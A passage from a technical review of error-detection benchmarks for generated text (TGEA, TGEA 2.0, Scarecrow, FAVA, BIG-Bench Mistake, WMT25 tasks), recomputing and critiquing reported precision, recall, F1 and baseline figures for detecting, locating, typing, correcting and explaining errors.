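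Precision and recall at one cutoff allow a rough estimate of what would happen at others. Assume that a detector's scores for correct sentences follow a bell curve, and that its scores for erroneous sentences follow another of the same width but with a higher centre. The distance between the two centres, in standard deviations, is

$$d = \Phi^{-1}(r) - \Phi^{-1}(f)$$

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, r the recall and f the false-positive rate. RoBERTa with α = 0.3 had a recall of 21.9% and a false-positive rate of 6.3%, which gives a d of 0.76. Without the weights, d was 0.82. The two values are close, as they should be if weighting mainly moved the cutoff.

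On a balanced set with the best cutoff, accuracy would be Φ(d/2), or about 65% to 66%, which is close to what He and colleagues measured on TGEA. At 18.42% prevalence, the best F1 would be around 40%, well above the 31.10% for marking everything as an error. These estimates depend on the bell curves, but they suggest that the detectors were about equally good in the two studies. Most of the difference between "67% accuracy" and "14% F1" comes from the prevalence and the cutoff.

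Forty per cent is still far below the human F1 of 74.51%, but the human figure comes from a small sample. All four percentages exactly fit a sample of 151 sentences, 25 of them erroneous, in which people correctly flagged 19 and wrongly flagged seven. With so few errors, their true recall could plausibly be anywhere from 55% to 90%.

The annotators' training results suggest a narrower gap between models and people. On their last batch of 800 texts, newly trained annotators agreed with the reviewers' verdict 76.0% of the time, with an F1 of 74.1%. Both figures can be right only if at least a third of the texts contained errors, so the batch was closer to an even split of texts with and without errors. On an evenly split set, the people in the benchmark test would average about 85% and the models about 65%. The models were clearly worse than people, but perhaps by 10 to 20 points rather than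 the 43 points between the best model's F1 and the human F1.

### Locating the error span in TGEA

In TGEA, a system had to mark the error span and the associated span together, but He and colleagues computed F1 separately for each kind of span.

| System | Error span F1 | Associated span F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 1.74% | 4.22% |
| ALBERT | 28.10% | 26.24% |
| BERT | 27.66% | 25.30% |
| RoBERTa | 27.75% | 27.12% |

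The three models are practically tied. ALBERT had the highest F1 on error spans in the test set and the lowest in the development set.

The random baseline understates the score a model could get without being able to detect errors. The 1,218 erroneous test texts contain about 1,400 errors of three words each, so if these texts are of average length, around 13% of their words belong to an error span. A rule that marks every word would then get an F1 of about 23%. He and colleagues appear to have run this task only on erroneous texts. If so, the models scored just five points higher than that rule.

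They also report that models "benefit much" from learning to mark the two kinds of span together. Their evidence is a rise in F1 on error spans from 26.42%, for the best model that marked only those spans, to 27.66% when both kinds were marked. A gain of 1.2 points is too small for that description, especially without repeated runs to show how much the score varies by chance.

### Locating the error span in TGEA 2.0

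Ge and colleagues made span location easier by giving the model the gold MiSEW, the few words that reveal the error. The model received the whole sentence but only had to identify which words of the MiSEW were wrong. A MiSEW averages about 11 characters, compared with 44 for an erroneous sentence.

Their reported F1 scores do not match their precision and recall. Marking every word of the MiSEW has a precision of 24.59% and a recall of 100%, so its F1 should be 39.5%, but they report 36.67%. The last column of the table recalculates F1 from precision and recall.

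| System | Precision | Recall | F1 as reported | F1 recalculated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marking everything | 24.59% | 100% | 36.67% | 39.5% |
| RoBERTa | 21.14% | 15.15% | 15.86% | 17.7% |
| RoBERTa, α = 0.35 | 34.37% | 35.49% | 31.08% | 34.9% |
| MacBERT | 22.85% | 17.02% | 17.50% | 19.5% |
| MacBERT, α = 0.35 | 34.00% | 36.50% | 31.32% | 35.2% |

The reported F1 is always lower than the F1 calculated from the reported precision and recall, which would happen if F1 was computed for each sentence and then averaged. For example, if one sentence has a precision of 1 and a recall of 0.2, and another has the reverse, each has an F1 of 0.33. But their average precision and average recall are both 0.6, which would give an F1 of 0.6. An average of F1 scores can never be higher than the F1 calculated from average precision and recall. In the detection task, the reported F1 scores do match the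 precision and recall, because there is one decision per sentence and the counts cover the whole test set.

With either calculation, the models do no better than marking everything. A second trivial rule, picking one item of the MiSEW at random, does about as well. *TGEA 2.0 Supplementary Materials* gives the number of items per MiSEW, most often two to four. If the error span were always exactly one of these items, a random pick would be right about 35% of the time. Some error spans are only part of an item, so the true figure may be a little lower, but close to MacBERT's 31.32%.

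In one published example, the model misses the error in "Later, he adopted a total of four children, three boys and three girls." The annotators marked "four", but the model marked "children", the noun next to it. "Three boys" could also have been marked, since changing it to "one boy" would make the total correct. TGEA's rule to prefer the first possible span would favour "three boys", because the boys come before the total in the Chinese sentence. Giving the model the MiSEW shows it which words conflict, but not which of them the annotator chose to change.

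### Nearly zero without the hint

*TGEA 2.0 Supplementary Materials* also reports results for RoBERTa and MacBERT without the gold MiSEW. When trained to mark error spans directly, both models had an F1 of zero, and with α = 0.35 their F1 was still below 1%. Training them to mark the MiSEW and the error span together raised F1 to 1.55% for RoBERTa and 2.03% for MacBERT.

These scores are suspiciously low. On TGEA, similar models located error spans in whole texts with an F1 of 28%, after training on a third as many erroneous texts. TGEA has more redundancies, and a repeated phrase is probably easy to locate, but this could hardly account for a drop from 28% to 1%.

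The accuracy figures are also odd. Error spans are a small part of a sentence, so a model that marks nothing should be right about well over 90% of the characters. The reported accuracy is 75.4%, which is what a model would get by marking nothing if only the gold MiSEW were scored. Perhaps Ge and colleagues scored only the words of the MiSEW in these runs too. Either way, the models marked almost nothing, which is likely with the usual 50% cutoff when a class is this rare, so the scores are better evidence that the system was badly adjusted than that the task is impossible.

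### Scarecrow's span classifier

Dou and colleagues trained a detector on Scarecrow that locates and classifies errors in English text in one step. It takes a span of text and outputs one of the ten error types or "no error". The model is RoBERTa-large with extra layers and has 357 million parameters in total. It represents each span by its first word, its last word and its length.

The training data contained 1,063 paragraphs with 28,029 marked spans. The negative examples were random unmarked spans, three for every length of error span in the paragraph. For testing, the model classified every span of up to 30 words in 100 other paragraphs. A word's gold label was positive if at least one of the ten annotators had marked it.

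For comparison, they scored each annotator against the combined marks of the other nine.

| Type | Model precision | Person precision | Model recall | Person recall | Model F1 | Person F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bad math | none | 0.72 | 0 | 0.14 | none | 0.24 |
| Commonsense | 0.77 | 0.17 | 0.06 | 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.04 |
| Encyclopedic | none | 0.22 | 0 | 0.03 | none | 0.05 |
| Grammar and usage | 0.29 | 0.30 | 0.23 | 0.04 | 0.26 | 0.08 |
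| Incoherent | 0.59 | 0.69 | 0.34 | 0.15 | 0.43 | 0.24 |
| Off-prompt | 0.67 | 0.88 | 0.29 | 0.31 | 0.41 | 0.46 |
| Redundant | 0.23 | 0.88 | 0.82 | 0.35 | 0.36 | 0.50 |
| Self-contradiction | 0.08 | 0.51 | 0.23 | 0.09 | 0.12 | 0.16 |
| Technical jargon | 0.18 | 0.61 | 0.74 | 0.12 | 0.29 | 0.20 |
| Needs Google | 0.59 | 0.78 | 0.96 | 0.20 | 0.73 | 0.32 |

The model had a higher F1 than a single person on five of the ten types. People were more precise on every type except commonsense errors, but their recall was very low.

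That low recall partly results from comparing one annotator's marks with the combined marks of several others. Suppose each annotator notices a certain kind of problem one time in five, independently of the others. Nine people together will mark 87% of these problems, and a tenth person will mark only 20% of what they marked. Even if that person marks only real problems, their F1 would be about 0.33. The model learned from the combined marks of ten people, so training rewarded it for marking everything that anyone might object to. It could therefore beat one annotator on this measure without being better than a careful reader at finding errors.

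The model's best result was on "needs Google", which is not really an error type. Names, dates and figures in news text nearly always get this label, and a model can recognize them without knowing whether they are correct. The label for technical jargon is similar. Without these two labels, and counting the missing scores as zero, the average F1 is 0.21 for the model and 0.22 for a person.

The model never found a math or factual error. It found 82% of the words in redundant passages, but more than three-quarters of the words it marked as redundant were false alarms. The choice of negative examples may have contributed to these false alarms. A paragraph of 110 words has almost 2,900 possible spans of up to 30 words, and annotators marked about 27 spans per paragraph. The model was trained on only a small sample of the unmarked spans, so errors were probably much more common in its training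 examples than in the test.

### Why finding errors was hard

Ge and colleagues suggest two reasons for the poor results on TGEA 2.0. First, sentences that the generating models got wrong are also hard for BERT-style models. Second, an error usually involves only a few of a sentence's 44 characters, and a system has to connect distant parts of the sentence to detect it. For TGEA, He and colleagues mention a lack of data, but as a reason for the results on correction.

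The models more likely lacked the knowledge to see a conflict, for example that soy sauce is not an oil, than the ability to find a few wrong characters in a long sentence. Even with the gold MiSEW, which leaves only about 11 characters to choose from, they did no better than trivial rules. Distance is not a convincing explanation either, because the error span and the associated span in TGEA are seven words apart on average, and BERT-style models compare every word of a text directly with every other.

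Comparing TGEA with TGEA 2.0 gives no reason to expect that another few thousand training examples would help detectors much. The TGEA 2.0 detectors had eight times as many training sentences as the balanced TGEA set provides, and three times as many erroneous ones. BERT's accuracy on TGEA was 64.94%, and the bell-curve estimate for models of similar size on TGEA 2.0 is 65% to 66%. The comparison is rough because the texts and labelling rules were different.

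A check by He and colleagues implies that about one in ten detection labels is wrong. If these mistakes are unrelated to the detector's, a detector with a measured accuracy of 67% would have a true accuracy of about 71%. Noise in the test labels can therefore account for only a few points of the 27-point gap between the detector and people. Noise in the training labels could also lower the detector's accuracy, but people scored 93.57% against the same kind of label.

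In TGEA 2.0, annotators and models both saw each sentence without the rest of its paragraph, so the missing context doesn't give people an unfair advantage. It does make the labels less consistent, because two annotators may imagine different contexts for an odd sentence. Ge and colleagues had annotators rate their confidence in each sentence. They were "very confident" about 62% of the erroneous sentences, "confident" about 35% and "unconfident" about 2%. Recall for each group would show whether the detectors mostly missed the sentences that annotators were less sure about.

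**Small models** are the most plausible explanation and the least tested. On TGEA, RoBERTa-large was 1.9 points more accurate than BERT-base. For TGEA 2.0, Ge and colleagues used only 12-layer models for detection and trained them for three passes over the data, which took about 20 minutes. Models of this size have learned a good deal of grammar but have limited knowledge of the world, and commonsense errors make up a fifth to a quarter of the errors in these datasets.

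### Larger models on TGEA

Testing much larger models on the same sentences would help decide between these explanations, but little such testing has been done. *OpenEval* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2024) included TGEA's tasks in a broad evaluation of 14 Chinese models in December 2023. Nine were open models with 6 to 72 billion parameters, and five were commercial. The models received instructions but no examples or fine-tuning.

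Liu and colleagues report that open and commercial models both did badly on commonsense reasoning, the category that contains the error-finding tasks, and that the commercial models had no clear advantage. Many open models struggled with it regardless of size, which seems to count against the idea that the earlier detectors were simply too small.

The evidence is weak, however. The main results average error detection with other commonsense tasks, such as understanding dialogues, so a low score doesn't show how well any model found errors. The models also had no chance to learn the annotators' conventions, which a fine-tuned detector picks up from thousands of examples. And models from 2023 are a poor guide to those of late 2026.

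TGEA's sentences and labels have been public since 2021, so a current model's high score on a new test could partly reflect answers in its training data. Liu and colleagues have a similar concern about their own datasets, which they plan to replace after each round because developers may be familiar with them by then.

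## Experiments on naming and correcting errors

After a system detects an error in a sentence, it still has to name the type of error and correct it. Ge et al. and He et al. tested both tasks using only erroneous sentences. Their models scored low even though they did not have to detect which sentences contained errors.

### Choosing among five types

The table gives test scores for naming an error's broad type. The gold error span was supplied in the TGEA 2.0 tests but not in the TGEA tests. The first row is calculated from the mix of types in each dataset, excluding TGEA's "other" errors.

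| System | TGEA accuracy | TGEA macro-F1 | TGEA 2.0 accuracy | TGEA 2.0 macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always the most common type | about 34% | 10% | about 27% | 8% |
| Random guessing | 24.25% | 20.00% | not reported | not reported |
| ALBERT | 34.38% | 20.56% | not tested | not tested |
| BERT | 41.31% | 31.05% | not tested | not tested |
| RoBERTa | 44.16% | 37.20% | 52.70% | 53.20% |
| MacBERT | not tested | not tested | 53.11% | 53.11% |

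The random baseline matches what you would get by drawing error types in proportion to their frequency. Always answering "redundancy" is a simple baseline with higher accuracy. ALBERT did no better than this, and RoBERTa beat it by about ten points.

On TGEA 2.0 the models scored 26 points above the trivial baseline. Their macro-F1 was about the same as their accuracy, so their performance did not come only from the common error types. Having the gold span probably explains much of the improvement over TGEA, though the training set also had three times as many erroneous sentences. About 14% of TGEA's erroneous sentences contain more than one error, and without a marked span the input does not show which one to classify.

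Redundancy was the easiest error type to name in TGEA, with 53.91% of cases named correctly. Repeated phrases are visible in the text, but redundancy is also the most common type, and a model tends to predict the most common type when the evidence is unclear.

### When the repair decides the type

The type of an error can depend on how the annotator chose to correct it, and giving a model the gold span removes this ambiguity only in some cases. One TGEA sentence lists six companies and calls them the five most active stocks in April. The annotators changed 5 to 6, which made the error a commonsense error about numbers. If they had deleted a company instead, the error would have been a redundancy. A gold span that marks "5" indicates that the number has to change.

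In another sentence, a Chinese official announces that "we will work with Russia, China and other countries". The annotators replaced "China" with "France" and classed the mistake as a commonsense error. They could also have marked the same span as a redundancy and deleted "China".

This ambiguity limits what any system can score, but it can't explain most of the shortfall. By the end of their training, TGEA 2.0's annotators matched the reviewers on 88.4% of the broad types, while the fine-tuned models were 35 points lower. People can evidently learn which repair the project prefers, and a model trained on tens of thousands of examples could too.

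Mishra and colleagues define some of FAVABench's error types by how the error can be corrected. A mistake is an "entity" error only if changing one entity makes the sentence true, so a detector has to work out the correction before it can name the error type.

### Correction from start to finish

For correction, He and colleagues used BERT-GEC, a model that takes a sentence and BERT's representations as input and writes out a corrected version word by word. Ge and colleagues also used BERT-GEC, and they fine-tuned BART, a model trained to restore damaged text, on sentences with the gold error span blanked out.

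| Dataset | Model | Knows where the error is | Precision | Recall | F0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TGEA | BERT-GEC with BERT | no | 0.60% | 6.30% | 0.74% |
| TGEA | BERT-GEC with RoBERTa | no | 0.82% | 4.15% | 0.98% |
| TGEA 2.0 | BERT-GEC | no | 1.17% | 3.10% | 1.33% |
| TGEA 2.0 | BART | yes | 14.17% | 33.15% | 16.01% |

Dividing recall by precision gives the number of edits a model made per gold edit. On TGEA, this ratio is about five for the RoBERTa version and more than ten for the BERT version. If each error counts as one gold edit, the RoBERTa version made about six edits per sentence and the BERT version about twelve, in sentences of 26 words of which only about three were wrong.

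He and colleagues blame the small dataset and the difficulty of the errors. The large number of edits suggests that the dataset is a cause. A model that writes out the whole corrected sentence has to learn to copy nearly all of the original, and fewer than 10,000 training examples may not be enough for that. Leaving the text unchanged would score an F0.5 of zero, slightly below these models, but would result in better text than their edits do.

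On TGEA 2.0, BART was shown where the error lay and scored an F0.5 twelve times as high as that of a different model without this information. Not all of the gain comes from knowing the location, since the models differ and BART only had to fill a gap.

### One accepted answer among many

A score of 16% may understate how good the corrections were. The Chinese word for soy sauce ends in the word for oil, and in the soy sauce sentence the annotators replaced only the first part of that word, which gave "peanut oil is a kind of vegetable oil". With that part blanked out, a model could write "sesame", "olive" or "rapeseed" and the sentence would be equally true. Each of these answers counts as both a wrong edit and a missed one because it differs from the annotators' answer.

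Good corrections that differ from the annotator's wording lower F0.5 heavily. Suppose there are 100 errors, and one system corrects all of them well but matches the annotator's wording in only 25. Its precision, recall and F0.5 are all 0.25. A second system corrects only those 25 errors and leaves the other 75 in the text. Its recall is also 0.25, but its precision is 1, so its F0.5 is 0.63 even though its text is much worse.

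This affects some error types more than others. A repeated phrase usually has one obvious repair, while a commonsense error about a country, a product or a motive may have dozens. He et al. did not measure how often annotators agreed on corrections, so we don't know what a second person would have scored. Having people rate a few hundred of BART's answers as acceptable or not would show how much of the missing 84% is real failure.

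### What survives a chain of stages

A working tool would have to do all the tasks in turn. The table below starts with the 4,220 errors in the test set and multiplies by the best test recall that Ge and colleagues report for a trained model at each stage.

| Stage | Best recall | Errors left |
|---|---|---|
| Detecting the sentence | 23.84% | 1,006 |
| Extracting the MiSEW | 42.94% | 432 |
| Locating the error span | 36.50% | 158 |
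| Naming the type | 53.05% | 84 |
| Correcting the error | 33.15% | 28 |

Fewer than one error in 140 would be found, named and corrected. A tool that did not name errors would correct 52 of them, or 1.2%.

This is an illustration, not a measurement. It assumes the stages are independent, so an error that passes one is no more likely than any other to pass the next. Obvious errors probably pass several stages, so more errors would survive. But the models that located, named and corrected errors were given gold labels from earlier stages, and they would do worse with another model's mistakes. The recalls for the MiSEW and the span also count words, not whole errors.

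One comparison suggests that the illustration is roughly right. Without the detection and naming steps, the chain would correct 5.2% of errors in sentences already known to be wrong. BERT-GEC, which did the same job in one step, had a recall of 3.1%.

Recall also doesn't count false alarms. The detector in the first row would pass about 1,100 correct sentences into the chain along with 860 erroneous ones, and a corrector that always changes something would damage the correct ones. Even a chain of five good stages, each with a recall of 90%, would lose 41% of the errors.

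### FAVA's types and edits

FAVA, the 7-billion-parameter model that Mishra and colleagues trained on planted errors, reads an answer along with five retrieved Wikipedia passages. In one pass, it reproduces the answer with tags marking the errors, their types and the corrections. For each sentence, it had to determine which of the six error types were present.

| System | Has retrieved passages | Types, ChatGPT's answers | Types, Llama 2 70B's answers | Any error, ChatGPT | Any error, Llama 2 70B |
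|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | no | 18.8 | 24.1 | 50.1 | 68.4 |
| ChatGPT | yes | 24.4 | 27.8 | 64.8 | 72.8 |
| GPT-4 | no | 34.2 | 42.5 | 60.8 | 74.2 |
| FAVA | yes | 48.1 | 47.2 | 79.6 | 80.3 |

All figures are F1 scores in percent. FAVA scores more than 30 points lower when it must name the type of error than when it only has to decide whether a sentence contains one.

Mishra and colleagues gave GPT-4 no retrieved passages because of the cost, so its comparison with FAVA is uneven. On Llama's answers, the passages raised ChatGPT's type score by 3.7 points, and GPT-4 trailed FAVA by only 4.7, so GPT-4 might have nearly matched FAVA with them. On ChatGPT's answers, GPT-4 trailed by 14 points, which is too much for the missing passages to explain. Both prompted models date from 2023, so these results don't show how FAVA would compare with a current model.

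On Llama's answers, Mishra and colleagues report average scores of 47.2 for FAVA and 42.5 for GPT-4. They define the average as the plain mean over the six error types, but their scores for the separate types average 41.1 and 29.9. They may have pooled the counts, which would give common types more weight. By the plain mean, FAVA leads by 11 points instead of five. Scores for the rare types are also unstable. GPT-4's F1 on relation errors was 60.0 for Llama's answers and 16.6 for ChatGPT's.

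To test the corrections, the researchers had several models edit machine-written biographies and compared the biographies' FActScores before and after the edits. FActScore uses language models to split a text into single facts and check each one against Wikipedia.

| Editor | ChatGPT's biographies | Alpaca 13B's | Alpaca 7B's |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 66.7 | 42.5 | 38.8 |
| ChatGPT | −8.1 | −0.5 | −0.9 |
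| ChatGPT with passages | −4.0 | +1.4 | +0.4 |
| Llama 2 | −14.1 | −19.8 | −20.2 |
| Llama 2 with passages | −8.0 | +6.1 | −6.6 |
| FAVA | +3.3 | +9.3 | +4.4 |

FAVA was the only editor that improved all three sets of biographies. Much of its gain depended on the reference text it was given. On the biographies written by Alpaca 13B, the gain was 1.7 points with one retrieved passage and 4.5 with five. Reordering the passages and adding the introduction of the person's Wikipedia article raised it to 7.6.

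An editor can raise a text's FActScore by deleting false claims as well as by correcting them. If six of a biography's ten claims are right and an editor deletes two of the false ones, the share of supported claims rises from 60% to 75%, even though no error was corrected. FAVA is trained to delete four of the six types of error. The score can also be wrong, because a model produces it.

People also checked 50 outputs from FAVA and 50 from ChatGPT with passages. They accepted 55.7% of FAVA's detections and 63.5% of its edits, against 23.9% and 17.2% for ChatGPT. This supports FAVA's lead without relying on an automatic judge, but the checkers still rejected more than a third of its edits.

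### Reasoning errors with the location supplied

Reasoning errors allow a cleaner test of how much knowing an error's location helps in correcting it, because the final answer shows whether the correction worked. *LLMs cannot find reasoning errors, but can correct them* (Tyen, Mansoor and colleagues, 2023) introduced BIG-Bench Mistake, a set of 2,186 step-by-step solutions by Google's PaLM 2 to problems from five simple tasks, such as sorting words alphabetically. The gold label for each solution is its first wrong step, or "no mistake".

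At least three people labelled each solution in four of the tasks, and a program labelled most of the fifth. The people agreed almost perfectly (Krippendorff's alpha of at least 0.979), so noisy labels can't explain the models' low scores. GPT-4, the best of the five models, gave the right location for 52.87% of the solutions.

Tyen and colleagues then tested correction separately, with PaLM 2 revising its own work:

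1. A program supplied the location of the first mistake from the gold label.
2. PaLM 2 rewrote that step with random sampling, until it produced something different or had made eight attempts.
3. It continued from the new step to a new final answer.

Nothing told the model what was wrong with the step. For comparison, the researchers repeated the procedure from a random location.

| Task | Best accuracy at finding the mistake | Wrong answers fixed, true location | Wrong answers fixed, random location | Right answers spoiled, true location |
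|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting words | 44% | 23.5% | 11.8% | 11.1% |
| Tracking swapped objects | 91% | 43.9% | 20.4% | 6.7% |
| Logical deduction | 75% | 36.9% | 21.6% | 11.4% |
| Arithmetic | 44% | 18.0% | 10.6% | 0% |
| Closing brackets | 44% | 18.1% | 5.2% | 6.8% |

The first column shows the best result across all models and prompting methods. Asking about each step separately found more mistakes but also produced more false alarms on correct solutions.

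Tyen and colleagues conclude that finding mistakes is the main bottleneck, but their results support a weaker claim. In most tasks, models corrected about twice as many wrong answers when given the true location of the mistake as when given a random one, yet at least 56% of the wrong answers stayed wrong even with the true location. The title's claim that models "can correct" errors fits the results on the swapped-objects task much better than those on arithmetic.

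Whether correction improves accuracy also depends on how often the original answers are right. On the swapped-objects task, a model that starts at 50% accuracy would rise to 68.6%, while one that starts at 99% would fall to 92.8%. By the same calculation, correction stops helping once the starting accuracy reaches about 87%.

In a simulation, gains outweighed losses in most tasks once the error locations were 60–70% accurate. Tyen and colleagues trained a small model to find mistakes in tasks it had not seen in training. It beat a prompted PaLM 2 on four of the five tasks but was right at most 38% of the time. All these models are several generations old, so their difficulties with bracket matching are weak evidence about the models of 2026.

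### Severity instead of type in translation

Each year the Conference on Machine Translation (WMT) runs contests for systems that judge translations. *Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems* (Lavie, Hanneman and colleagues, 2025) describes the 2025 contest, which had separate tasks for marking errors and correcting them. In the paper's example, a system translates the Italian for "We don't speak Italian" as "I don't speak Spanish!"

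WMT's MQM scheme records a category and a severity for each error, and the penalty for a major error is usually five times that for a minor one. The simpler ESA scheme, used for 14 of the 16 language pairs in 2025, omits the category. *MetricX-25 and GemSpanEval* (2025), which describes one of the contest entries, reports that the contest ignored categories even for the other two pairs.

Systems had to label each error span as major or minor. They were scored by character-level F1, with half credit when they marked the right characters but gave the wrong severity.

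| System | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GemSpanEval, a fine-tuned Gemma 3 27B | 27.7% | 10.9% | 13.5% |
| XCOMET-XXL, a baseline trained on MQM data | 21.0% | 12.6% | 12.6% |
| AIP, OpenAI reasoning models with instructions | 9.8% | 20.2% | 11.6% |
| AutoLQA, a fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini | 15.6% | 9.7% | 9.1% |
| Second human annotator | 47.0% | 48.3% | 47.5% |

The gap between systems and people is smaller than it appears in the table. The human figures for the 14 language pairs with a second annotator average 40.0%, not 47.5%. In four of these pairs, whole translations were hopeless or in the wrong language, dialect or script, which raises the average because two people easily agree on marking everything. For the other ten pairs, the second human averages 27% and GemSpanEval 10%. On English to Japanese, the second human scored 12.0% and AIP 10.1%.

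The ranking also depends on the averaging method. AIP scored lower than GemSpanEval when Lavie and colleagues pooled the characters from all translations, but much higher (30.3% to 13.5%) when they averaged the scores of individual translations.

The human labels no longer include the error type either. *In the Blind* (2026) reports that the 2026 human evaluation contains 561,481 error spans. Annotators graded each one as major or minor, and the category field is always empty.

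Error types may still be useful as instructions. In *Rubric-as-Experts*, Xu, Shen and colleagues (2026) gave small Qwen3 models descriptions of MQM error types to look for. With more descriptions, the models found more errors but also raised more false alarms, so the researchers trained a selector to choose the relevant types for each translation. On Chinese-to-English translation, the 8-billion-parameter model reached an F1 of 33.8% with a recall near 70%, which implies a precision of only about 22%. The researchers did not score the types themselves.

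### Correcting translations

The 2025 correction task used 6,000 translations from English into six languages. Each came with a quality score and marked error spans, both produced automatically. The main measure was the change in COMETKiwi, a model trained on human ratings that scores a translation against its source:

$$\Delta\text{COMET} = \text{COMET}(\text{source}, \text{corrected}) - \text{COMET}(\text{source}, \text{original})$$

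Three teams submitted six systems, and the organizers added two baselines.

| System | Method | Average change |
|---|---|---|
| SurreyPAI-S1 | translate the source again | +0.020 |
| Phrase-S1 | improve fluency, with reasoning steps | +0.003 |
| Baseline 2 | correct the text using marked errors | 0.000 |
| Baseline 1 | translate the source again with one model | 0.000 |
| Pacifico | explain the errors, then correct them | −0.006 |
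| Phrase-S3 | correct errors only | −0.006 |
| Phrase-S2 | improve fluency | −0.010 |
| SurreyPAI-S2 | blank out the marked words and fill the gaps | −0.011 |

*Can QE-informed (Re)Translation lead to Error Correction?* (Padmanabhan, 2025) describes both SurreyPAI entries. The winning entry discards the faulty translation and has one of six open models translate the source again, using an automatic quality score to guide the choice. This hardly counts as correction if correction means a minimal edit. Lavie and colleagues also divided each system's gain by the amount of text it changed. Their figures imply that the winner changed roughly as much as a complete rewrite would, while Phrase-S3 changed about a quarter of the text.

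Padmanabhan's other entry, which came last, works much like BART on TGEA 2.0. The main difference is that Ge and colleagues blanked out gold spans, whereas the contest supplied spans from an automatic detector. If these spans were about as accurate as those from XCOMET-XL, the detector used for Baseline 2, which had 19% precision in the span task, most of the blanked words were fine. The contest therefore shows that poor error locations can be worse than none, but not how well current models correct a translation when the marked errors are right.

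Many of the original translations were also already good, so there was more room to make them worse than to improve them. English to Icelandic, where the originals were weaker, was the only language pair on which seven of the eight systems improved the translations.

Even the winning system gained less than half of 0.048 on COMETKiwi, the difference that Lavie and colleagues estimate two translation systems need for an 80% chance that their human scores differ significantly. Also, a system that uses one automatic quality score to pick its output may do well on a related score without producing better translations.

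WMT (2026) lists a yes-or-no task for its latest contest instead of a correction task. Systems identify the translations that contain no errors and could be released without a human check.

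## Experiments on explaining errors

A correction shows what a system would change, but not whether it understood the error. In the rationale task, the system has to explain why the text is wrong, and explanations are even harder to score than corrections.

### TGEA's rationale task

He and colleagues gave this task to NEZHA-Gen, the small model that had written the sentences. They joined each erroneous sentence to its annotator's rationale with the Chinese for "The reason behind the errors in this sentence is:" and fine-tuned the model on the combined text. For the test sentences, the model had to continue from the same phrase, with no indication of which words were wrong.

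| NEZHA-Gen | BLEU | ROUGE-L | BERTScore |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without fine-tuning | 0.04% | 6.83% | 54.27% |
| Fine-tuned | 0.06% | 9.02% | 56.17% |

He and colleagues conclude that training can improve performance on the task, but the gain is only about two points on ROUGE-L and BERTScore and almost nothing on BLEU. The fine-tuned model's BERTScore is 56%, but a model with no training on the task already gets 54%.

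They also found that the model's rationales were usually much longer than the annotators', which average nine words, and suggested that this lowered BLEU. Length can explain only a small part of the low score, because an output three times as long as the annotator's rationale would still score about 29% BLEU if it contained that rationale word for word. More likely, the model seldom identified the error. The best fine-tuned detector misclassified a third of TGEA's texts when it only had to decide whether a text contained an error.

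### What word overlap rewards

Word-overlap metrics can score a wrong explanation above a right one. In the archery example, "An archer would not compete in the shot put" has a BLEU score of 0 and a ROUGE-L of 0.24 against the annotator's rationale. "Shot put and archery belong to similar categories" is wrong, but it has a BLEU score of 0.71 and a ROUGE-L of 0.88 because it only swaps the rationale's "different" for "similar". BERTScore may not separate the two explanations properly either, because "similar" and "different" occur in much the same sentences and so tend to have similar numerical representations.

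The low scores are therefore weak evidence about the quality of TGEA's rationales, as higher scores would have been. A few hundred human ratings would have been more informative. Scoring one annotator's rationale against another's would also have helped, by showing how high BLEU can realistically go.

He et al. suggest turning the task into multiple choice, as in VCR, a dataset of questions about images in which a system picks the right rationale from several. Each item would then have one right answer, so accuracy would be enough to score systems. The wrong options would be hard to write, though. If they come from other sentences, a system given a sentence about archery can pick the only option that mentions archery without understanding the error. If they are about the same sentence, some may also be acceptable explanations. Multiple choice would also only test whether a system can recognize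 a good explanation, which is easier than producing one.

### Marking words instead of writing reasons

Ge and colleagues avoided the scoring problem by replacing the rationale with the MiSEW, the few words that let a person see and correct the error. A system reads a sentence containing an error and decides whether each word belongs to the MiSEW.

| System | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
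| Marking every word | 30.45% | 100% | 43.63% |
| RoBERTa | 39.66% | 25.00% | 26.96% |
| RoBERTa, α = 0.4 | 44.12% | 42.94% | 38.76% |
| MacBERT | 39.72% | 25.02% | 27.00% |
| MacBERT, α = 0.4 | 44.75% | 41.66% | 38.22% |

The best F1, 38.76%, is almost five points below the score for marking every word. The model had still learned something, since it marked about 30% of the words and 44% of its marks were right, compared with 30% for random marks. As in erroneous text detection, the cutoff was too strict for a good F1. Weighting the loss with α = 0.4 amounts to a cutoff of 40%. Under the rule by Lipton and colleagues, the best cutoff would be not far above 22%, unless the model could have scored much higher than marking every word does.

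Even with a better cutoff, the models would still have scored well below newly trained annotators, who reached an F1 of 0.77 on this task. The annotators, however, extracted the words after locating and correcting the error themselves.

A set of words works well as an explanation when the reader can work out how the words are related. Given "18", "15", "remaining" and "11", most people will do the subtraction. But because the set doesn't include the relation, a system can find the right words without working it out. For instance, marking every number in a sentence with several numbers is often a good guess.

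The same set can also fit more than one explanation. The sentence about the dismissed students has a third error, in a phrase that translates as "dissatisfaction with the school being withdrawn". All of these words are in the MiSEW. The annotators called "the school" redundant and deleted it, but a reader who saw only the set could just as well conclude that the writer wrote "the school" but meant "the students". Missing words are even harder to explain from the set, because it can contain only the words around the gap.

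### Right verdict, wrong reason

By 2024, general-purpose models could write fluent explanations on request, and researchers began to check whether the reasons they gave were true. Kamoi, Das and colleagues introduced the ReaLMistake benchmark in *Evaluating LLMs at Detecting Errors in LLM Responses* (2024). It contains 900 responses by GPT-4 and Llama 2 70B to three tasks: writing maths problems that meet a list of requirements, checking claims against evidence, and deciding whether a question can be answered. The researchers prompted detectors to judge each response and explain the judgement.

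For each of five detectors, the researchers read the explanations in 20 cases per task and sorted them by whether the verdict was right and whether the reasoning was correct, insufficient, wrong or absent. GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus gave fairly good explanations but made some mistakes, especially on the maths problems. The three open models more often gave wrong reasons even when their verdict was right, and they reported errors in correct responses. The sample is small, at 60 cases per detector, and all five models are now far out of date.

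When errors are common, a detector can often be right that a response contains an error but wrong about what the error is. About 62% of GPT-4's responses in ReaLMistake contain an error, so a detector that flags every response gives the right verdict about 62% of the time, even if its explanations are wrong.

In *RealCritic*, Tang, Li and colleagues (2025) measured how poorly a critique's verdict predicts the quality of its reasoning. They had people rate critiques from CriticBench, a benchmark that counts a critique as good if it correctly judges whether a solution is right.

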